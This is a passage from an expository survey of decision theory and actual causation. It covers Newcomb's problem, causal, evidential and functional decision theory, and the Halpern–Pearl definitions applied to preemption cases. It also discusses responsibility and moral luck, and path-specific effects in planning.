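Raising the arm makes it certain that the claim is false and loses $1, while keeping it down wins $1. But the causal formula uses the same probability p for the claim whichever act is chosen. On that formula, raising the arm is worth 11p − 1 and keeping it down is worth 11p − 10, so the agent should raise the arm, which is certain to lose $1.

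Kment concludes that one should reason evidentially assuming that facts outside one's influence determine the act, reason causally assuming that they don't, and average the results, weighted by how likely each assumption is. This compromise still needs a causal concept to identify which facts are outside one's influence. Others defend the causal theory as it stands. In *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, Fusco (2024) answers a related dilemma about determinism, partly by treating laws of nature as predictors.

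### What Suzy will believe once she has chosen

Suppose Suzy thinks she is equally likely to take one box or two, and so gives the closed box a 0.5 chance of being full. Her probability of getting a million given that she takes one box is 0.99, but her probability that she would get a million if she took one box is only 0.5, on the causal reading. She can also ask how probable that counterfactual is, given that she does take one box.

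Fusco's *The Gibbard-Harper Collapse Lemma for Counterfactual Decision Theory* (2025) develops a proof from Gibbard and Harper's 1978 paper that this last probability equals the first, 0.99. Fusco first presented the result in a 2017 talk, *Counterfactuals, Centering, and the Gibbard-Harper Collapse Lemma*.

The proof assumes that Suzy's degrees of belief obey the laws of probability and that conditional probabilities are ratios, as above. It also assumes two principles about counterfactuals. The first is modus ponens: if A is true, and S would be true if A were, then S is true. The second is conditional excluded middle: either S would be true if A were, or S would be false. Together they imply that whenever A is true, the counterfactual A □→ S is true exactly when S is. So:

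P(A □→ S | A) = P((A □→ S) and A) / P(A) = P(S and A) / P(A) = P(S | A)

Strong centering, a weaker principle than conditional excluded middle, is also enough. On this principle, no other world is as close to the actual world as the actual world is to itself, so if A is true, what would happen if A were true is what does happen.

The paper's abstract suggests that all three probabilities must be the same, but the proof does not affect the 0.5 and does not show that the causal theory, as Gibbard and Harper stated it, reduces to the evidential one.

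The collapse matters for the philosopher Andy Egan's proposal that agents should use the causal beliefs they would have after acting. In Egan's example, Mary wants to shoot a dictator, but only if she will hit him. She is fairly sure of her aim, but a brain lesion that makes people murderous also ruins their aim, so shooting would give her reason to think she has the lesion. Egan concludes that she should not shoot, but he also thinks that one should take both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

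Suppose Mary updates on her own act by conditionalisation, so her new degrees of belief are her old ones conditional on having acted. Egan's rule then becomes the evidential theory and recommends taking one box. Fusco proves a similar result for Lewis's version, which uses counterfactuals about chances, assuming that chances are facts about individual possible worlds.

Causal theorists could take this to show that Egan's argument was just the old evidential one. Fusco prefers to say that people should not conditionalise on counterfactuals about chances, just as they arguably should not when they learn that something "might" be the case. If that is right, Suzy can know that taking one box would leave her confident of getting a million without taking this into account now.

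### Depending on a decision procedure

Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) argue in *Functional Decision Theory* that agents should take one box in Newcomb's problem and smoke in the gene case. In their theory, an agent treats its decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and asks which output would lead to the best outcome.

Yudkowsky and Soares compare the agent and the predictor to two calculators on opposite sides of the world, both working out 6288 + 1048. Neither calculator influences the other, but both displays depend on the sum. They call this relation subjunctive dependence. A good predictor has in effect computed Suzy's decision function, so when she supposes that the function outputs "one box", she supposes that the prediction was different too. The gene does not compute her decision function, so when she considers not smoking, she holds her chance of cancer fixed.

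They support the distinction by imagining a causal decision theorist who can make a binding commitment. Such a person would gladly commit, before the predictor made the forecast, to taking one box, but would see no point in committing never to smoke. Causal decision theorists can accept this, since an early commitment influences the forecast and a later choice does not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that, for the same reason, they can recommend cultivating a disposition to take one box while maintaining that the act itself is irrational.

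They also say that the predictor rewards irrationality. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that this begs the question against a new theory. They agree that it would be unfair to reward people for following a particular rule, such as choosing the option that comes first in the alphabet, but Newcomb's predictor pays according to the act it predicts, however the agent arrives at it. This reasonably answers the charge of unfairness, but Suzy could still get an extra $1,000 by taking both boxes now.

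Their theory also requires Suzy to suppose something mathematically false when she considers her alternatives, because a fixed function has only one output for a given input. Philosophers have no agreed account of what would follow from such a supposition. Suzy also still needs causal concepts to work out the effects of each output. On this theory, choosing would require a broader relation than influence, one that also covers dependence on mathematical facts.

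### Whether deliberation or causation comes first

The causal side's arguments so far rely on the assumption that we can say what influences what and then use the answer in choosing. Hitchcock (1996) asks whether theories of causation might instead get their structure from what choosers need. Probabilistic theories of causation and of choice both have to discount misleading correlations, and both do so by dividing the possibilities into suitable cases and comparing probabilities within each case.

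Price defends a view of this kind. Lewis thought that one could not understand objective chance without understanding how it guides degrees of belief, and Price says something similar about causation. For Price, learning that acts of one kind influence outcomes of another means learning that someone considering such an act should treat it as evidence for the outcome. Causal language is a convenient way to express this evidence, much as a programming language is more convenient than machine code.

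On this view, if Suzy's choice really is evidence for her about what is in the closed box, then the contents causally depend on her choice, and both decision theories recommend taking one box. In the gene case, Price thinks an agent who treats smoking as a sign of the gene is mistaken about the evidence, for the reasons behind the tickle defence.

| View | Newcomb's problem | Smoking gene |
|---|---|---|
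| Evidential, without the tickle defence | One box | Don't smoke |
| Causal | Two boxes | Smoke |
| Functional | One box | Smoke |
| Price | One box | Smoke |

A causal decision theorist will object that Price has just changed the meaning of "cause". Price would let others keep the old meaning, but says that rational choice should then follow the evidence rather than the causes. His argument starts from Lewis's own view that people with a trustworthy crystal ball should believe it over the known chances. Price constructs cases in which such foreknowledge concerns what will happen given each choice, and says that following it amounts to evidential decision theory. *Decision and foreknowledge* defends a version of causal decision theory and argues that such cases pose no new threat to it.

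Fernandes (2016), in *A Deliberative Account of Causation*, also starts from deliberation. On her account, taking an umbrella causes one to stay dry if and only if deciding to take it in order to stay dry, after proper deliberation, would be good evidence that one will stay dry. She thinks this explains why people should care about causes, and that James Woodward's interventionist theory cannot, because it defines causation and control in the same terms. She also argues that deliberating before a decision undermines the decision's value as evidence about the past, and that this is why people cannot normally bring about earlier events.

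If Price or Fernandes is right, the chooser's causal concept is not optional, because meeting the needs of choice makes it the concept it is. But the umbrella formula is about types of act and outcome, so it can explain why throwing stones is a way to break bottles without identifying whose stone broke a particular bottle.

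## Two stones thrown at a bottle: what a judge needs to know

Suzy and Billy both threw stones at a bottle. Suzy threw slightly earlier, and her stone shattered the bottle a moment before Billy's flew through the space where it had stood. His aim was as good as hers, so the bottle would have broken even if she had not thrown. The owner wants to know who broke it.

Almost everyone would say that Suzy did. This is the case of late preemption that Céspedes used to compare rules of choice. Hitchcock explains that in late preemption the backup process is still under way when the effect occurs, whereas in early preemption, such as the poisoning, it stops beforehand.

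If assigning responsibility requires the concept of actual causation, as Hitchcock and Gallow think, then the owner needs a concept that picks out Suzy but not Billy. Such a concept is hard to define, and it is not obvious that everyone who assigns responsibility needs it.

### Why dependence is not enough

Neither throw passes the but-for test, because the other stone would have broken the bottle anyway. Lewis's 1973 theory improved on the test by allowing a cause to be connected to its effect through a chain of events, each depending on the one before. Hitchcock shows how this helps with early preemption. Suppose that Billy throws only if he sees that Suzy hasn't. If her stone had disintegrated in mid-air, he still wouldn't have thrown, and the bottle would have survived. So the shattering depends on the flight of her stone, which depends on her throw. In late preemption, Billy's stone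 is already in the air and would break the bottle even if hers disintegrated, so the shattering doesn't depend on the flight of her stone and the chain is incomplete.

Following chains of causes can also give results that few people would accept. If Suzy throws a stone at a window and Billy leaps in to block it, her throw leads to his block, and his block saves the window. On Lewis's theory, her throw is therefore a cause of the window's staying intact.

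Without Suzy's throw, the bottle would have broken a moment later. On what philosophers call the fragility strategy, this means that the shattering depended on her throw, because a shattering at a different time or in a different way would have been a different event. Lewis rejected this strategy because it would also count a breeze that slowed Suzy's stone by a hundredth of a second as a cause of the shattering. *Making a Contribution and Making a Difference* argues that this rejection led to a widespread confusion among philosophers between the two concepts in its title. In those terms, Suzy's throw contributed to the shattering but made no difference to whether the bottle broke.

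Let ST be 1 if Suzy throws, BT be 1 if Billy throws, and BS be 1 if the bottle shatters. For someone deciding whether to throw, a single equation is enough: BS = ST or BT. It gives the fate of the bottle for every combination of throws. But it treats the two children alike, so any rule that relies on it alone must count both throws as causes or neither. Halpern and Pearl therefore added SH, for Suzy's stone hitting the bottle, and BH, for Billy's stone hitting it:

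- SH = ST
- BH = BT and not SH
- BS = SH or BH

When both children throw, SH is 1, BH is 0 and BS is 1. If we set ST to 0, SH becomes 0, BH becomes 1, and BS stays 1.

The equation for BH assumes that Suzy's stone arrives first, which may seem to build in the answer. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, points out that one could instead let the circumstances determine who hits first, without affecting the analysis. Either way, the judge needs to know whose stone hit the bottle, which the chooser did not need to know.

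### A definition that separates the throwers

Halpern and Hitchcock (2013), in *Graded Causation and Defaults*, take a definition that Halpern and Pearl published in 2005 and add a requirement about normality. Let M be the model and u the background circumstances, which here lead both children to throw. The outcome is φ, and ¬φ means that φ does not occur. The symbol ⊨ means "makes it true that", and [X ← x′] means "if an intervention set X to x′". Then X = x is an actual cause of φ in (M, u) if three conditions hold:

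- **AC1:** (M, u) ⊨ (X = x) and φ. The cause and the outcome both actually happened.
- **AC2:** One can divide the model's variables into two groups, Z and W, with X in Z, and find alternative settings x′ for X and w′ for W such that:
  - **(a)** (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′, W ← w′] ¬φ, and the resulting situation is at least as normal as the actual one.
  - **(b)** (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x, W′ ← w′, Z′ ← z*] φ, for every subset W′ of W and every subset Z′ of Z, where z* stands for the actual values.
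- **AC3:** X is minimal, so no smaller part of it satisfies AC1 and AC2.

Z contains the causal path from X to the outcome, and W contains all the other variables. AC2(a) is the but-for test, except that it lets us set the variables in W to values w′, which may be their actual values or different ones. With W set to w′, the outcome must not occur when the cause is removed.

AC2(b) limits this permission. When we put the cause back, the outcome must occur whether we keep all or only some of the changes to the surroundings, and no matter which parts of the path we also return to their actual state. This ensures that the changes have not interfered with the process that actually produced the outcome. AC3 removes irrelevant extras. Without it, if dropping a lit match caused a fire, dropping the match and sneezing would also count as a cause.

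AC1 and AC3 clearly hold for Suzy's throw. To test AC2, we can take W to contain only BT and set BT to 0. For Billy's throw, the parallel choice is to set ST to 0.

| Test | Suzy's throw | Billy's throw |
|---|---|---|
| AC2(a): remove the throw and the rival throw | ST = 0, BT = 0: bottle intact | BT = 0, ST = 0: bottle intact |
| AC2(b): put the throw back, with BH at its actual value of 0 | ST = 1, BT = 0, BH = 0: bottle breaks | BT = 1, ST = 0, BH = 0: bottle intact |
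| Result | Passes | Fails |

Suzy's throw also passes AC2(b) in every other combination, because her stone hits whenever she throws. It meets the normality requirement too, if we assume that leaving bottles alone is at least as normal as throwing stones at them.

No other choice of W makes Billy's throw a cause. Without his throw, the bottle stays intact only if SH is 0, so any choice of W that satisfies AC2(a) must prevent Suzy's hit. AC2(b) then requires the bottle to break when Billy throws, Suzy's stone does not hit, and BH is at its actual value of 0. But the bottle doesn't break if neither stone hits it. Billy's throw therefore fails AC2(b) because his stone never actually hit the bottle.

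Halpern's modified definition gets the same results more simply. It has no AC2(b), and it replaces AC2(a) with this condition, where w* stands for the actual values of W:

(M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′, W ← w*] ¬φ

We may now freeze other variables only at their actual values. To test Suzy's throw, we freeze BH at 0 and set ST to 0. Neither stone hits and the bottle survives, so her throw is a cause. To test Billy's throw, we set BT to 0. Suzy's stone still hits and the bottle breaks, whichever other variables we freeze, so his throw is not a cause. AC2(b) is unnecessary because restoring the cause while the variables in W keep their actual values reproduces what actually happened.

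Newer work reaches the same verdict on Suzy by different methods. *Actual Causation and Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2025) replaces BH in the model with chance, so the bottle might not have shattered without Suzy's throw. *Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps* (2026) still treats the two stones as the standard test of preemption and counts only Suzy's throw as a cause. Beckers and Vennekens deny that a preempting act is a cause in cases like the poisoning, but they hold that Suzy, not Billy, produced the shattering.

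Philosophers agree much less about how to define actual causation. Andreas and Günther, in *The Epochetic Analysis of Causation Compared to Counterfactual Accounts*, argue that their analysis, which departs from the counterfactual approach, fits people's causal judgments better. Hitchcock thinks that no definition so far captures those judgments perfectly, and suspects that actual causation, like justice, may have several sides and perhaps no precise definition.

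### What a rescuer learns from the definition

Halpern knows of no convincing way to show that a definition of actual causation is right, and says the best we can hope for is to show that it is useful. Fischer (2023), in *Actual Causation and the Challenge of Purpose*, asks what it is supposed to be useful for. Following James Woodward, Fischer treats causal concepts as tools that people can try to improve. If a tool has two jobs, a change that helps with one may hinder the other. Fischer calls this the challenge of purpose, and judges the Halpern–Hitchcock definition by how well it does two jobs, finding places to intervene and assigning responsibility.

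Most of the definition helps with intervention. One reason for AC1 is that back pain has many possible causes, and a doctor needs to know which of them is causing a particular patient's pain. AC3 saves effort by leaving out factors that make no difference. AC2(a) helps identify acts that matter only in combination. For example, stopping Suzy would save the bottle if somebody also stopped Billy.

AC2(b) does not help a rescuer decide what to do. To save the bottle, the rescuer would have had to stop both throws, whichever stone arrived first, so knowing whose stone hit is no help. Without AC2(b), the definition would count both throws as causes, and the rescuer needs to stop both.

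Fischer accepts that we may single out Suzy because we have better evidence about her, since we saw her stone hit the bottle but have to work out what Billy's would have done. Fischer denies that this justifies singling her out. The story stipulates that Billy's stone would have broken the bottle, and a rescuer who knows this has no reason to ignore him. If Billy is usually the more reliable thrower, someone who wants to protect future bottles should worry about him more. Hitchcock's 2017 claim that actual causation guides the planning of combined interventions doesn't help either, because the same combination is needed here whichever stone hits first.

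The modified definition suggests another way to defend the distinction. To show that whether the bottle shatters depends on Suzy's throw, we only have to keep BH at its actual value of 0, whereas to show that it depends on Billy's, we have to change something that actually happened. Keeping things as they are might be easier than changing them. But Fischer points out that, in practice, someone would have to act to keep BH at 0. Once somebody has stopped Suzy, Billy's stone is heading for an intact bottle, so the rescuer has to block the stone or take the bottle away, just as if Billy had been the only thrower.

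A rescuer would still be wrong simply to drop AC2(b). Fischer raises a counterexample from Hopkins and Pearl in which a prisoner dies (D) if B fires a gun that A has loaded or if C loads and fires a different one, so D = (A and B) or C. In Halpern's telling, A loads B's gun, B does not shoot, and C does. Without AC2(b), A's loading the gun would count as a cause of the death, because the prisoner survives if A does not load and C does not shoot. AC2(b) rules this out, since he also survives if A loads and C does not shoot. (In Fischer's version A leaves the gun unloaded, but the point is the same.) Here the restriction suits a rescuer, who should have stopped C and did not need to do anything about A.

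A simpler test than AC2(b) handles both cases. The rescuer can look for the smallest set of acts that somebody would have had to change together to prevent the outcome. This set contains both throws in the bottle case and only C's shot in the prisoner case. The test requires knowing only what would follow from each combination of acts, so the rescuer needs the concept of influence but not that of actual causation. This counts against Fischer's suggestion that even people who only want to intervene may need several causal concepts.

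### Whether Billy deserves less

Someone who assigns responsibility also has reason to keep most of the definition. A court usually asks how a particular harm came about, so the events it considers must have happened. It also needs a more permissive test than the but-for test, which would support Suzy's weak excuse that Billy would have broken the bottle anyway. She would be right about Billy, but Fischer thinks we should still hold her responsible.

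The but-for test counts neither throw as a cause, AC2(a) on its own counts both, and AC2(b) then excludes Billy's. Whether a judge needs AC2(b) depends on whether Billy deserves different treatment from Suzy. That question is easy to dismiss when only a bottle is at stake, so Fischer makes Suzy and Billy assassins. Different clients have hired them to kill the same innocent person, and neither knows about the other. They fire almost simultaneously, but Suzy fires a little earlier, and her bullet kills the victim instantly.

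On a moral-influence theory, the purpose of holding people responsible is to prevent future harm. Moritz Schlick, whom Fischer quotes from a 1939 translation, called punishment "an educative measure", meant to reform the wrongdoer and deter others. J. J. C. Smart, Daniel Dennett and Manuel Vargas have proposed related accounts. On such a theory, a judge has as much reason to punish Billy as Suzy, because he was just as willing to kill and letting him off would not discourage future assassins. Like the rescuer, this judge is trying to prevent harm and so has no use for AC2(b).

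A moral-influence theorist might still support a general rule of punishing only successful killers, perhaps because deaths are easier to prove than attempts. But that reason is one of convenience, and it would not apply when everybody knows that both assassins fired.

Retributivists believe that wrongdoers deserve punishment in proportion to the wrong they did, and that it is good in itself for them to receive it. Michael Moore, whose view Fischer uses as the main example, thinks that a person who causes harm has done a greater wrong than one who tries and fails. On his view, if two people shoot at an innocent victim with the same intention and equally little excuse, and only one kills the victim, the killer deserves more severe punishment.

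Moore relies partly on how guilt feels. People feel guiltier when they cause the harm they intended than when they try and fail, and they feel relieved after a near miss. Moore applies this to preemption too. Although Billy wanted the victim dead and the victim is dead, Moore thinks Billy could appropriately feel relieved, since only Suzy "owns" the death, and say, "I almost did a great wrong, but as luck would have it, I didn't".

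A judge who agrees with Moore needs AC2(b), or another condition that distinguishes the two assassins, such as the one in Halpern's modified definition. Facts about influence on the death don't distinguish them, since the victim would have died without Suzy's shot and also without Billy's.

### The reply from moral luck

Moore's critics can start from the words "as luck would have it". Moral luck, which Bernard Williams and Thomas Nagel made famous, is the apparent dependence of blame on things outside a person's control. Suzy and Billy did the same thing with the same intention, a fraction of a second apart, and opponents of moral luck say that the difference in timing should not affect how we judge them. On this view, Billy is as blameworthy as Suzy, and a judge who only wants to know how much blame each deserves can ignore whose bullet arrived first.

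These opponents need to explain the guilt and the relief. Fischer lists several philosophers who explain the guilt in other ways, including Susan Wolf, David Enoch and Andrei Marmor. Billy's relief might come from expecting a lighter sentence. Defenders of moral luck can answer that luck affects much more than results. If Billy had never met a client who wanted someone killed, he would not have fired at all. If luck always cancelled blame, we might be able to blame people for very little.

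The feelings are weak evidence for Moore's view in any case. Billy would feel this relief only after learning that somebody else's bullet had killed the victim, so the feeling depends on a judgment about actual causation. It shows that people care about such judgments, but opponents of moral luck already accept that and think people care too much. Fischer does not take sides, but regards Moore's view as deeply rooted in our practices of blame.

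Retributivists and moral-influence theorists could also each take either side of the dispute. A retributivist judge could hold that the wrong lies in firing at an innocent person, and that Suzy and Billy deserve equal punishment for it. This judge would not need AC2(b) in sentencing. Judges need the condition only if they think that what people deserve depends on what they actually brought about.

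We also hold people responsible for reasons other than punishment. The owner of the bottle may just want a new one. In Hitchcock's version of the story, where the children break a window, Suzy's parents have to pay for it because she is a minor. An opponent of moral luck could think that the children behaved equally badly and still send the whole bill to Suzy's parents, because her stone did the damage. Someone who mainly wanted to discourage stone-throwing might divide the bill between the families.

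So whether assigning responsibility requires actual causation depends on the purpose of assigning it. Fischer sees the conflict between purposes as tentative support for more than one concept of actual causation. However, none of the three concepts in Fischer's companion paper would suit the rescuer. Even the broadest, contributing actual causation, excludes Billy because it has a condition like AC2(b).

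Hitchcock and Gallow's pair of concepts fits the case better, as long as we don't assign one to people choosing actions and the other to judges. Schlick's judge chooses a sentence for its effects on future behavior and so needs to know what punishment influences, while Moore's judge needs to know who killed the victim. A judge who wanted a sentence to be both deserved and effective might need both concepts.

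## A pill with two opposite effects: plans, paths and finer causal concepts

Contraceptive pills can cause thrombosis (blood clots inside the vessels). Pregnancy can cause it too, and the pill prevents pregnancy, so taking the pill raises a woman's risk of thrombosis in one way and lowers it in another. Germund Hesslow published this case in 1976 as a problem for theories in which causes make their effects more probable.

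Some invented numbers show how the two effects could cancel. Let X be 1 if a woman takes the pill and 0 if she doesn't, let M be her chance of becoming pregnant, and let Y be her risk of thrombosis on a made-up scale:

- M = 0.7 − 0.6X
- Y = 0.1 + 0.5M + 0.3X

The pill adds 0.3 to the risk directly, by a route that doesn't go through pregnancy. It also lowers the chance of pregnancy by 0.6, which changes the risk by −0.6 × 0.5 = −0.3, so the total effect is 0.

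| Risk of thrombosis | No pill | Pill | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pregnancy left to chance | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0 |
| Pregnancy prevented by other means | 0.10 | 0.40 | +0.30 |

If the woman is only deciding whether to take the pill, the first row contains all she needs to know about thrombosis. (She probably also cares about whether she gets pregnant, but that belongs in the value she gives each outcome.) The formulas of causal decision theory use no causal concept finer than this total effect.

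But suppose she also plans to have a coil fitted, which would prevent pregnancy by itself. The pill would then have no pregnancy to prevent, so taking it would only add 0.3 to her risk. She could not work this out from the total effect of 0, because she needs to know how the pill affects her risk apart from preventing pregnancy.

### Isolating one route

A path-specific effect is the part of a cause's effect that travels along one route. Weinberger, in *Path-Specific Effects*, defines it as how much a change in the cause would change the outcome if only that route transmitted the change. In a linear model like the one above, the effect along each route is the product of the numbers on it, and the total effect is the sum of these products. This calculation doesn't work when two causes interact, so that the effect of one depends on the level of the other.

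Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, gives an example with a drug that causes headaches. One patient takes aspirin if and only if she has taken the drug, and the drug cures her only in combination with aspirin. Let Y(x, m) be 1 if she recovers with treatment x and aspirin level m, and 0 if she doesn't. Let M(x) be the amount of aspirin she would take under treatment x. There are two ways to isolate the drug's direct effect:

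- **Controlled direct effect:** Y(1, m) − Y(0, m), for some chosen aspirin level m
- **Natural direct effect:** Y(1, M(0)) − Y(0, M(0))

The controlled direct effect is 1 if we choose to give her aspirin and 0 if we choose to withhold it. The natural direct effect uses whatever aspirin she would have taken without the drug, which is none, so it is 0. The natural indirect effect, Y(0, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0)), is also 0, because aspirin without the drug doesn't cure her. But the drug's total effect is 1, so the two natural effects don't add up to it. Weinberger instead adds to the natural direct effect the benefit she would lose if she took the drug without aspirin, which gives 0 + 1 = 1.

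At first, the two versions seem to match the two uses of a causal model. Pearl calls the controlled version pragmatic, because it predicts what would happen if doctors prescribed a fixed dose of aspirin. The natural version is "attributional", because it measures how much of an improvement is due to the drug itself. A similar question arises in discrimination law. In a 1996 case, a US court asked whether the employer would have acted the same way if the employee had been of a different race or sex and everything else had been the same.

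But Pearl shows that the natural version guides choices too. Suppose the manufacturer is considering removing the drug's headache side effect. Patients would still take aspirin for their ordinary headaches, some more than others, so the manufacturer needs to know how well the drug would work with each patient's usual intake. Fixing everyone's aspirin at the same dose would not show this. A legislator might also consider forbidding employers to ask about an applicant's sex. If employers had no other way of finding out, the indirect effect, through qualifications, would predict the differences in hiring that remained. The manufacturer uses the same kind of quantity to choose an action as the court uses to assign responsibility.

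Neither of them has to start with a theory of actual causation. Nancy Cartwright argued in the 1980s that separating the pill's two effects requires facts about actual causation, such as whether the pill kept a particular woman from getting pregnant. Weinberger thinks this was a mistake. The definitions above compare what would happen under different settings, and they apply even if nobody ever takes the pill. They describe what the pill tends to do along each route. So a planner could need to know about routes without needing to know what actually caused what.

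### Hitchcock's argument from plans

Hitchcock nevertheless thinks there is a connection, and argued for it in a 2017 article, "Actual Causation: What's the Use?". 清水 (Shimizu) summarises the argument in Japanese in *Hitchcock「現実因果は何の役に立つのか」（2017）*.

Suppose that Suzy throws a stone and breaks a window, while Billy stands ready to throw if she doesn't. Hitchcock imagines "wiggling" Suzy's throw to see how the window is affected. The change affects the window by two routes, one direct and one through Billy, and the two effects cancel. If we hold fixed the fact that Billy doesn't throw, only the direct route is left, and the window breaks if and only if Suzy throws. On Hitchcock's view, someone who says that her throw caused the breaking is reporting a path-specific effect of this sort. This helps explain why people usually make such claims afterwards. Once the window is broken, it is settled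 that Billy didn't throw, so it is natural to hold that fixed, but beforehand there is no reason to assume it.

Suzy can decide whether to throw without any of this, as Hitchcock agrees. But suppose Chris wants to protect the window. If Chris can stop only Suzy, stopping her is pointless, because Billy will throw instead. If Chris can also stop Billy, stopping Suzy is worthwhile. Hitchcock thinks that planners often reason backwards in this way. They settle on the last step towards a goal and then ask what an earlier step would achieve, given that the last step will follow. The last step may block some of the routes by which the earlier step affects the outcome, so planners need to know what the earlier step does along the remaining routes.

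His more realistic example is a city council that wants more people to cycle and fewer of them to injure their heads. It is considering making helmets compulsory. The law would protect cyclists who fall, but it might also cause accidents, for instance if drivers leave less room when they overtake somebody in a helmet. And it might put people off cycling, which would reduce head injuries in a way the council doesn't want. Two more paths run through both the number of cyclists and the number who wear helmets. The council could deal with the bad effects by subsidising helmets, getting a local celebrity to wear one in advertisements and building cycle lanes. Hitchcock warns that knowing about one good path is not enough, since the law by itself might increase head injuries.

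In a later talk, *Actual Causation, Causal Paths, and Plans*, Hitchcock claims more generally that knowing about causal paths is unnecessary for one-shot decisions but crucial for plans with several steps.

"Crucial" may be too strong, because the council could treat each package of measures as a single act and work out its consequences, just as the second row of the thrombosis table compares two combinations of contraceptives. This requires only the concept of influence, applied to several variables at once. But ten optional measures can be combined in 1,024 ways, and no council will evaluate them all. Paths are valuable because they make the search manageable. For example, a council that knows the law would discourage cycling because helmets are expensive can go straight to subsidies.

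It is harder to see why the council would need actual causation, since it hasn't passed the law yet and there are no effects to explain. Hitchcock answers that claims of actual causation pick out the path-specific effects that are useful in plans. He means this to explain why people care about actual causes, not to define them. In the interview with Marshall, he compares such claims to a consumer price index, which sums up many price changes in one number. A summary like this could help someone who doesn't have the whole causal model.

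Fischer's objection from the bottle case also applies here. If both children had thrown, Chris would have had to stop both, whichever stone arrived first, so a summary naming only Suzy would leave out half the plan.

This counts against relying on ordinary judgments of actual causation to find paths, but not against using paths in planning. Fischer's doctoral dissertation, *Actual Causation* (2021), concludes that we can make sense of certain causal claims only if their function is to indicate who is responsible.

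### Total, path-changing and contributing causes

Fischer nevertheless thinks that actual causes are useful for preventing outcomes, as long as we distinguish three kinds. We test for each kind by changing the supposed cause and seeing whether the outcome goes away. The kinds differ in what else we may change during the test.

| Kind of actual cause | Other variables during the test | How to prevent the outcome |
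|---|---|---|
| Total | Left to respond | Change the cause |
| Path-changing | Some frozen at their actual values | Change the cause and counteract what this sets off |
| Contributing | Some set to other values | Change each contributing cause separately |

A total cause is the but-for cause of the common law. The test for path-changing causes is close to Halpern's modified definition. The test for contributing causes is close to the earlier definition and includes its extra condition, AC2(b). As Fischer points out, every total cause is also path-changing, and every path-changing cause is also contributing. The table's advice for each kind applies only to causes that don't also belong to a narrower kind.

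Assassin, who poisons the drink while Backup waits, is a path-changing cause of the death but not a total one. If two gunmen shoot the victim at the same moment and either bullet would have been enough, each is only a contributing cause. In both cases a rescuer has to stop two people. The rescuer can see both gunmen as threats because they are already shooting. But Backup becomes an immediate threat only when somebody stops Assassin, and the rescuer might not find out about Backup until then.

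Fischer's example of what can go wrong is a toaster that blows a fuse whenever someone switches it on. The blown fuse is only a path-changing cause of the lack of toast, because without it there would be a short circuit and a fire, and still no toast. An owner who bypassed the fuse because it seemed to be preventing the toast would be worse off.

The same distinction matters when we look back at the council's helmet law. Suppose that Suzy wears a helmet because of the law, a car passes too close, and she falls without hurting her head. The helmet protected her head during the fall, but we can't conclude that the law made her better off. The driver might have given her more room if she had been bareheaded, and then she wouldn't have fallen.

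### The henchman, the light bulb and the two officers

Fischer uses the three kinds to explain some cases that are awkward for a single definition. In the first, a gang leader and his henchman both shoot an enemy. The bullets arrive together, and either would have been enough to kill him. The henchman shoots if and only if the leader does:

- henchman shoots = leader shoots
- enemy dies = leader shoots or henchman shoots

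Both men seem to be causes of the death, but in different ways. If the leader had held his fire, the henchman would have too, and the enemy would have lived. If the henchman alone had held his fire, the leader would still have killed the enemy. So the leader is a total cause and the henchman is only a contributing one. Halpern's modified definition doesn't count the henchman's shot as a cause by itself, because with the leader's shot held fixed, the enemy dies whatever the henchman does. The broader definition counts both men as causes but doesn't distinguish between them.

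In the second case, two people, A and B, each have a switch, and a bulb lights if and only if both switches are in the same position. A moves first. B wants the light on and copies A. If B had chosen the other position, the bulb would have stayed dark, so B's choice is a total cause of the light. If A had chosen differently, B would have followed and the bulb would still have lit. The light depends on A's choice only if we hold B's switch fixed, so A's choice is merely path-changing. Someone who wanted darkness could change B's choice alone, or could move A's switch and also keep B from following.

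The third case is called trumping. A major and a sergeant both order a corporal to advance, and he advances. He would have obeyed the sergeant if the major had said nothing, but he would have obeyed the major if their orders had conflicted. Jonathan Schaffer and David Lewis thought that only the major's order was a cause. Halpern and Pearl can get either verdict, depending on whether their model includes a variable for the sergeant's order taking effect. Fischer thinks that both orders are causes but that only the major's is a total cause, because the major could have made the corporal retreat whatever the sergeant said.

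The trumping case also shows that knowing something is a total cause may not be enough to choose an action. Persuading the major to keep quiet would not have stopped the corporal, because the sergeant's order would then have counted. The major would have had to give a different order. Something is a total cause if *some* change to it would be enough to prevent the outcome, but calling it a total cause doesn't specify which change.

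### Whether the three kinds track blame

A planner can use Fischer's three kinds to work out how many things to change and whether changing one will create a new problem. The three kinds subdivide the concepts useful for action; they are not separate concepts for planning and judging. In the dissertation, Fischer treats this as one form of pluralism and adds a second, about what causal concepts are for, which counts responsibility as a separate purpose.

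These kinds of cause don't rank people by how much blame they deserve. In an older version of the light-bulb case, the circuit gives a third person an electric shock. If A had no idea what the switch was for, the blame falls on B, who is the total cause. If A knew that B would copy and wanted the victim to suffer, A seems as guilty as B. But the equations are the same either way, and A is only a path-changing cause in both versions. The henchman, too, fired a lethal bullet at someone. He could truthfully say that the enemy would have died anyway, but that excuses him no more than it excused Suzy.

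A judge might still want to know who had control. The leader could have saved the enemy simply by not shooting, and some people would hold that against him. But a judge could take account of this influence without calling the leader a special kind of actual cause. Planners may not need the labels either if they have the equations, since they can work out from them that stopping the leader would have been enough. The labels are most useful for explaining the lesson to someone who doesn't have the model.

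James Woodward had already proposed a list of causal concepts for people who want to change things. Fischer notes that it includes total, direct and contributing causes, as well as actual causes, which Woodward treats as a single kind. The first three relate variables to one another, whether or not any particular event has occurred. X is a total cause of Y if changing X alone can change Y. It is a direct cause if changing X can change Y while every other variable in the model is held fixed, and a contributing cause if changing X can change Y along some route while the variables off that route are held fixed.

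With the numbers above, the pill is a direct and a contributing cause of thrombosis but not a total cause, even for a woman who has never taken it. Fischer's terms, by contrast, apply only once there is an event to explain. In Woodward's sense, Assassin's decision, as a variable, is a direct cause of the victim's death but not a total cause, even in the version of the story where Assassin loses heart and Backup is the killer. In that version, Assassin is not an actual cause of any of Fischer's kinds, because Assassin did not poison the victim.

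Weinberger warns against confusing a direct cause with a direct effect. A direct cause corresponds to an arrow in the model, while a direct effect is a quantity that can be zero even where there is an arrow. Pearl's drug is a direct cause of recovery because it works when aspirin is present, but its natural direct effect is 0 for the patient who takes aspirin only when taking the drug.

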